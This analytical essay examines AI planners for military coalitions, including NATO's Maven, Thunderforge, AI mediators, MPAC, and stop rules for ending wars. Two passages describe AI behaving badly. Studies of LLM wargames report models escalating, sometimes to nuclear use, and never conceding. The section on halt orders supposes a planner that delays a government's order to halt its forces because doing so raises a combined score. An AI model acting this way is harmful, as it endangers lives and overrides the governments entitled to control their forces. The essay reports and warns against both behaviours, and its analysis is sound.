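The NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA) completed its purchase of the Maven Smart System from the American company Palantir on 25 March 2025. NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) says the software will help commanders combine intelligence, find targets, plan operations and decide faster. Forsal.pl's Polish report *NATO stawia na AI Palantira* ("NATO bets on Palantir's AI") adds that the software detects Russian troop movements, finds gaps in NATO's defenses and recommends which units to move.

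NATO's version of the Maven Smart System met all the requirements of the alliance's operational command in June 2026. Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* reports that it is cleared for classified networks and that NATO can use it in real missions. Staff from all 32 member countries took part in a 2026 exercise that used it, according to NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *Exercise Steadfast Deterrence 2026 Concludes*.

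The United States has gone further in automating the planning itself. Its Thunderforge project, which began in 2025 with the American commands for Europe and the Indo-Pacific, drafts operation plans and orders. It is also meant to run automated wargames that compare the advantages and risks of different courses of action, according to DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* (2025). Several AI agents criticize a plan and look for weaknesses that human planners have missed. Indo-Pacific Command tried some of this in a tabletop exercise in June 2025, according to an IEEE Spectrum article excerpted in beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*.

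A later American project, Agent Network, scans intelligence and operational systems and gives commanders options within seconds. The Department of War promises in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* that the network will not select or strike targets on its own. The Pentagon's AI office, CDAO, says the network covers work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The three commands helping to develop it are all American.

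None of these official descriptions mentions a system that takes termination conditions from several governments, or specifies who enters the objectives. In NATO that would presumably be a military headquarters working from the North Atlantic Council's end state, so Maven would receive a single set of aims after the governments had settled their differences or agreed on wording that hid them. Thunderforge and Agent Network serve only one government.

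NATO's announcements do not explain where it keeps Maven's data either. NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* (2025) reports that Palantir's engineers develop the system with a growing number of NATO's own specialists. A senior NATO official quoted in the centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) said that members must be able to share data "while respecting national sovereignty". Admiral Pierre Vandier, who heads NATO's transformation command, said Europeans should own their data and decide what to share and with whom, according to Antena 3's *Țările europene din NATO vor să devină „suverane AI” față de SUA* ("NATO's European countries want to become 'AI sovereign' from the US"). A shared planner would have to work within those limits, so it could tell whether a partner was bluffing about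 fighting alone only if that partner shared data on its ammunition stocks.

Control of the software also matters, because a partner that could switch off a planner the others relied on could halt much of their war effort, whatever the coalition's rules said. Palantir said in October 2026 that neither it nor the US government could switch off NATO's Maven remotely, but Exame's *Palantir diz que não pode desligar IA que desenvolveu para operações* (2026) ("Palantir says it cannot switch off AI it developed for operations") notes that nobody independent has confirmed this.

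### Choosing, proposing or comparing

The three possible roles differ in who answers for the ending and in what a partner can do if it objects.

| What the planner does | Who is answerable for the ending | What happens when a partner objects |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the ending | Every government that adopted the rule, even if none wanted this result | The partner obeys, defies the choice or leaves |
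| Proposes compromises | The governments that accept a proposal | The planner revises it, and existing orders stay in force |
| Compares the partners' conditions | Each government, for its own conditions | The partner corrects or withdraws its entry |

A planner that chooses could break a deadlock, and governments might accept a rule before the war that they would reject during it. But the planner would have no soldiers to enforce its choices, so in practice they would bind only the weaker partners. If it chose to continue a war with Iran, the United States could ignore the decision, while a small partner that depended on American aircraft would have to comply. A prime minister would also struggle to tell parliament that the war was continuing because an ally's weight in a formula had gone up.

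If the planner only makes proposals, it avoids both problems, because nothing happens until governments accept. It could look through thousands of combinations of terms, dates and side payments, and a government might accept an idea from a machine that it would reject from a rival. The weakness is that the fighting continues by default while the partners consider one draft after another, which suits whichever of them wants to continue. The planner can also influence the result by choosing the order of its proposals.

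A planner that only compares governments' answers would ask each government the same questions before the situation arose. In April 2011 it could have asked NATO's members whether they would stop bombing if Gaddafi's army went back to its bases and aid got through, even if Gaddafi stayed in power. Their answers would have exposed the gap between the ministers' statement in Berlin and the article by the three leaders.

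Some coalitions survive because nobody asks about their disagreements, as when the Allies put off their quarrel over Poland in 1943. An enemy could also use a list of disagreements to find a partner to split off. Reporting only whether both partners would accept an offer is only slightly safer. Suppose partner A accepts anything above 40 and B's minimum lies somewhere between 40 and 100. A can ask about 70, then about 55 or 85 depending on the answer, and find B's minimum to within a point in six questions. The governments would have to limit the number of questions and agree on each one.

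The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg argued more broadly in *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that AI could make it harder for allies to fight together, because they have different technology and may not want to share sensitive data. It could also strain their decision-making, because AI speeds up a crisis while governments still need time to consult one another, and because an enemy could use false data or faked recordings to make allies distrust each other.

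His point about time is the strongest argument against letting the planner choose. Maven can reportedly cut some work from hours to minutes, but it doesn't speed up a cabinet that has to consult its parliament. If a planner sent new choices every few minutes, governments would end up approving decisions they had not had time to discuss. Comparing their conditions before a crisis could save time, because they would already know where they disagreed.

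### AI mediators

The best-known evidence that AI can help people agree comes from the Habermas Machine, a system that researchers at Google DeepMind named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They asked small groups of people in Britain about political questions such as the voting age. The procedure had four steps:

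1. Each member wrote down an opinion.
2. A language model drafted several statements for the whole group.
3. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule used those predictions to select one.
4. The members criticized the statement, and the system produced a revised version in the same way.

More than 5,000 people took part in the experiments. They preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56 percent of the time, and agreement within the groups rose by about eight percentage points. The human mediators were not professionals. The language model was also far weaker than current ones, so today's systems would probably write better drafts.

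A later study by Uchoa and colleagues compared this kind of mediation with voting. As summarized in *Fair Agents* (Forster, Müllner and colleagues, 2026), it found that mediation by a language model can favor marginalized groups, while voting rules tend to raise overall utility. The study tested only one voting rule, and others can give very different results. *Fair Agents* is about personalized recommendations, such as travel plans, but one of its warnings also applies to allies. When AI agents negotiate, the group may lean toward the agent that speaks first or the most articulate one. A government with a better AI system could gain an advantage unrelated to its troops or its stake in the war.

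Agreement is easier for lay discussion groups than for governments at war. The British participants lost nothing if they disliked their group's statement, and they had little reason to lie about their opinions. They spoke only for themselves and had no troops to withdraw. A foreign minister may privately accept a compromise that his voters or generals would reject, and he has good reason to hide how far he would go. The British participants also did not have to reach terms with an enemy who could read the result.

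Endorsement is also a poor test of an agreement about ending a war. A system that looks for the most popular wording may choose something like "operations will end when civilians are safe", which every partner can support because each understands it differently, as with the Libya resolution. A mediator for a coalition would need a second test, such as attaching several concrete situations to each draft and asking every government whether the war would be over in each one. If their answers differed, the governments would have agreed on the wording but not on when the war ends.

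In 1918, House acted as a mediator when he found a phrase about freedom of the seas that Lloyd George could put in a letter. A language model could suggest dozens of such phrases. But House also conveyed the threat that America might stop fighting, and the phrase might have achieved little without it.

### Wargames with language models

Early experiments gave little reason to trust language models with decisions in a crisis. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models, now several generations old, by letting them run eight fictional countries. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes.

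The worry also applies to newer models. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set three recent models against one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in nearly every game, and no model ever surrendered or fully gave way, however badly it was losing. A planner that behaved this way would be a poor judge of when a partner should settle. But these models were playing rival leaders, and a model advising several allies might behave differently.

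Military schools and research centers mostly use language models to help human players. SAGE, a wargaming tool from Johns Hopkins University, can play a leader's staff, foreign governments, the enemy or the umpire. When it plays every part, it "loves to go off the rails", one of its developers told Breaking Defense (2025). A few seminars at the US Army War College used language models to speed up the umpire's work in tabletop games, with positive results but some difficulties, according to War Room (2026). An article in Military Strategy Magazine draws on other experiments at the college to question whether such models are suitable for operational and strategic planning.

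None of these games tested whether a model could help allied governments agree on how a war should end, but they do suggest a modest use for one. SAGE can play hundreds of games in a few days, so a coalition could use it to find situations nobody had thought to ask about, such as an enemy government falling while its army fights on. The simulated result of each game would matter less than whether the partners agreed that the war was over.

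### Software that passes a dispute upward

Qian, Fang and Li (2026), in *MPAC*, designed a set of rules for AI agents that work for different principals on something they share, such as computer code. They assume that no principal has authority over another's agents, which is also true of allied governments. In its stricter form, the protocol handles a dispute like this:

1. Each agent announces what it intends to do and what this will affect before it acts.
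2. A coordinating program compares the announcements and reports any conflict.
3. The agents accept or dispute the report and can give their reasons.
4. If they cannot agree, one of them can escalate the dispute to a designated arbiter.
5. If nobody resolves it before a deadline, the program freezes the disputed part and blocks new changes to it.

The program rejects rulings from anyone without authority to make them, and an agent cannot appoint itself arbiter. A human must always be able to override the software.

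In one test, an agent fixing a security flaw and an agent tidying the same files agreed that the security fix should go first. In another, three agents planning a family holiday settled on one night in a guesthouse and one night camping. In a third, three agents reviewed code in 27 seconds, compared with 132 seconds when they had to take turns, but Qian and colleagues ran this test only once.

These disputes are easier to settle than a coalition's. The family could split the nights of its holiday, but two governments that disagree about overthrowing a regime can't take turns. Freezing computer code is also harmless because the files stay as they were, whereas in a war the enemy keeps moving. Blocking new orders could leave an offensive running under the old ones, and blocking new attacks could leave troops stranded in a bad position. A coalition would have to decide in advance whether a freeze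 meant blocking new orders or new attacks.

It would also need an arbiter, and no one has authority over sovereign governments. If the partners made one of themselves the arbiter, that partner would decide how the war ended. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that they assume an honest coordinator and do not fully protect against participants who lie.

A shared planner would be most useful to allies for announcing intentions in advance. Washington complained about Israel's attacks on Iranian fuel depots in March 2026 after they had happened, and earlier notice would at least have let the two governments argue beforehand. But a partner may prefer to act first. A government that hides a plan from an ally to avoid a veto, as Netanyahu reportedly did before the 2025 strike in Qatar, would also hide it from the planner.

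### Who can order a halt

A coalition could give the power to halt everyone's forces to any single partner, a majority, all the partners together, or a lead state. Applied to a moment of dispute in each of the five wars, these four stop rules would probably have worked like this:

| War and moment | Any partner | Majority | All partners | Lead state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First World War, October 1918 | Wilson could have halted every army before his allies had agreed terms | Fighting goes on until most accept the terms | Fighting goes on until all accept them, as happened | Depends on whether France or the United States leads |
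| Second World War, June 1943 | Stalin could have halted the British and Americans too | Fighting goes on | Fighting goes on | Fighting goes on, unless the Soviet Union leads and Hitler makes an acceptable offer |
| Iraq, 23 February 1991 | Italy or Syria could have prevented the ground war | The ground war probably begins | The ground war begins | The ground war begins, as happened |
| Libya, 22 June 2011 | Italy could have ended the bombing | Depends on the members that were not bombing | Bombing goes on, as happened | Bombing goes on, whether France, Britain or the United States leads |
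| Iran, 17 June 2026 | Trump's signature would have bound Israel | A tie, if Israel objects | Israel could have kept the United States fighting | Trump's signature would have bound Israel |

The majority result for 1991 is based on six governments whose leaders made their views fairly clear. The United States, Britain, France and Egypt opposed delay, while Italy and Syria favored more diplomacy. The coalition had several dozen members, and counting them all could have given a different result.

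The rules also differ in how often they would stop a war and in what the coalition would lose under each. For example, a coalition might have five partners, each with a 20 percent chance of wanting to stop in a given month, independently of the others. Their reservation points are 35, 40, 50, 60 and 70, and the enemy will concede up to 60.

| Rule | Chance of a halt in a given month | Least the enemy must offer to get one |
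|---|---|---|
| Any partner | 67% | 35 |
| Majority | 6% | 50 |
| All partners | 0.03% | 70, more than it will concede |
| Lead state | 20% | whatever the lead state accepts |

Real partners' wishes would be closer together than this, because a defeat or a new offer affects them all at once, but the ordering would still hold.

Letting any one partner stop the whole coalition from fighting is the safest rule for a government that fears being trapped in a war. It is also the best rule for the enemy, who can get a general ceasefire by satisfying only the least demanding partner. Without the rule, a separate peace with that partner would remove only one army from the war. Under such a rule, Hitler would have had a much stronger reason to make Stalin an offer in 1943, because a deal could also have stopped the British and American bombing of Germany.

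If every partner must consent to ending the war, the enemy can't end it by pressuring the weakest one, but the most determined partner can keep it going. No government would accept such a rule for its own troops. Trump would not have kept American aircraft over Iran just because Israel had voted against stopping, and a rule requiring him to do so would have failed the first time it was tested.

Majority voting is a reasonable compromise in a coalition of five or more similar states. It does not help when there are only two partners, and in a coalition like NATO's in Libya, members that take no risks could outvote those that do. A lead state can decide quickly and is clearly accountable, which is why the 1991 rule worked. But its partners have to trust it, and in 1918 they would not have agreed on which state should lead.

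Under any of these rules, each government should keep the power to halt its own forces without asking. A partner could be free to stop attacking at once, but the coalition could reasonably require notice before it withdrew air defense, supplies or bases. An army that left without notice would leave a gap in the line, while Norway's notice in 2011 gave the others time to replace its fighter jets.

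When the others depend on one partner, even this limited right gives that partner something close to a general stop rule. No wording can remove that difference in power, but a notice period would give the weaker partners time to prepare.

The planner should treat a government's order to halt its own forces as final and plan around it. If the planner instead weighed the order as one more preference, it might calculate that delaying A's halt by a week would raise the partners' combined score, and find reasons to delay.

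### Should a halt ever be automatic?

A coalition could also agree on conditions that would stop its attacks without anyone making a new decision. The main argument is that wars otherwise continue by default, while an automatic halt requires those who want to keep fighting to make the case for it.

A shared planner could also give the enemy a reason to comply. If Gaddafi had believed in 2011 that the bombing would stop once his army was back in its bases, he might have withdrawn it.

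The main danger is that an enemy would learn what triggers the halt and fake it. It could hide its artillery, wait for the attacks to stop and use the time to rearm, as Pershing feared the Germans would in 1918. It might also feed false reports into the planner. Some conditions, such as the end of a threat to civilians, are poorly suited to a machine because they depend on what the enemy intends to do next. Governments also change their minds about conditions they have written, as Bush did in 1991 when he ignored his own clause about burning oil fields. That clause, unlike a halt, would have widened the war. A mistaken halt is usually easier to reverse than a mistaken march on a capital, but it can still kill people. If NATO's aircraft had left Benghazi on a false report that the army had withdrawn, the city might have fallen.

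How reliable the trigger has to be depends on what the halt covers. Suppose the coalition gains 10 points by stopping when the enemy has really complied and loses 30 by stopping for a faked withdrawal. The automatic halt is then worthwhile only if more than three in four triggers are genuine. If the coalition stops its attacks but keeps its troops in position, its patrols in the air and its right to shoot back, it might lose only 5 to a fake, and the halt would be worthwhile if more than one in three triggers were genuine. Letting governments cancel a halt within a day would reduce the loss from a fake further, but it would also give the enemy less reason to believe in the halt.

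A fixed term for the fighting, like NATO's 90 days in Libya, needs no sensors. Authority to attack runs out unless the governments renew it, so the renewal vote serves as the stop rule. But the enemy knows when the term ends and can make a tempting offer just before that date, or wait, as the Taliban did before 2014. Shorter terms reduce the reward for waiting, though they also give governments less time between votes.

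A shared planner could be useful without deciding anything. Weeks before governments decide whether to continue the war, it could prepare one plan for continuing and another for stopping. The plan for stopping would set out the order in which each country's troops would pull back and who would protect them. Governments would then be less likely to renew the war because nobody had worked out how to end it.
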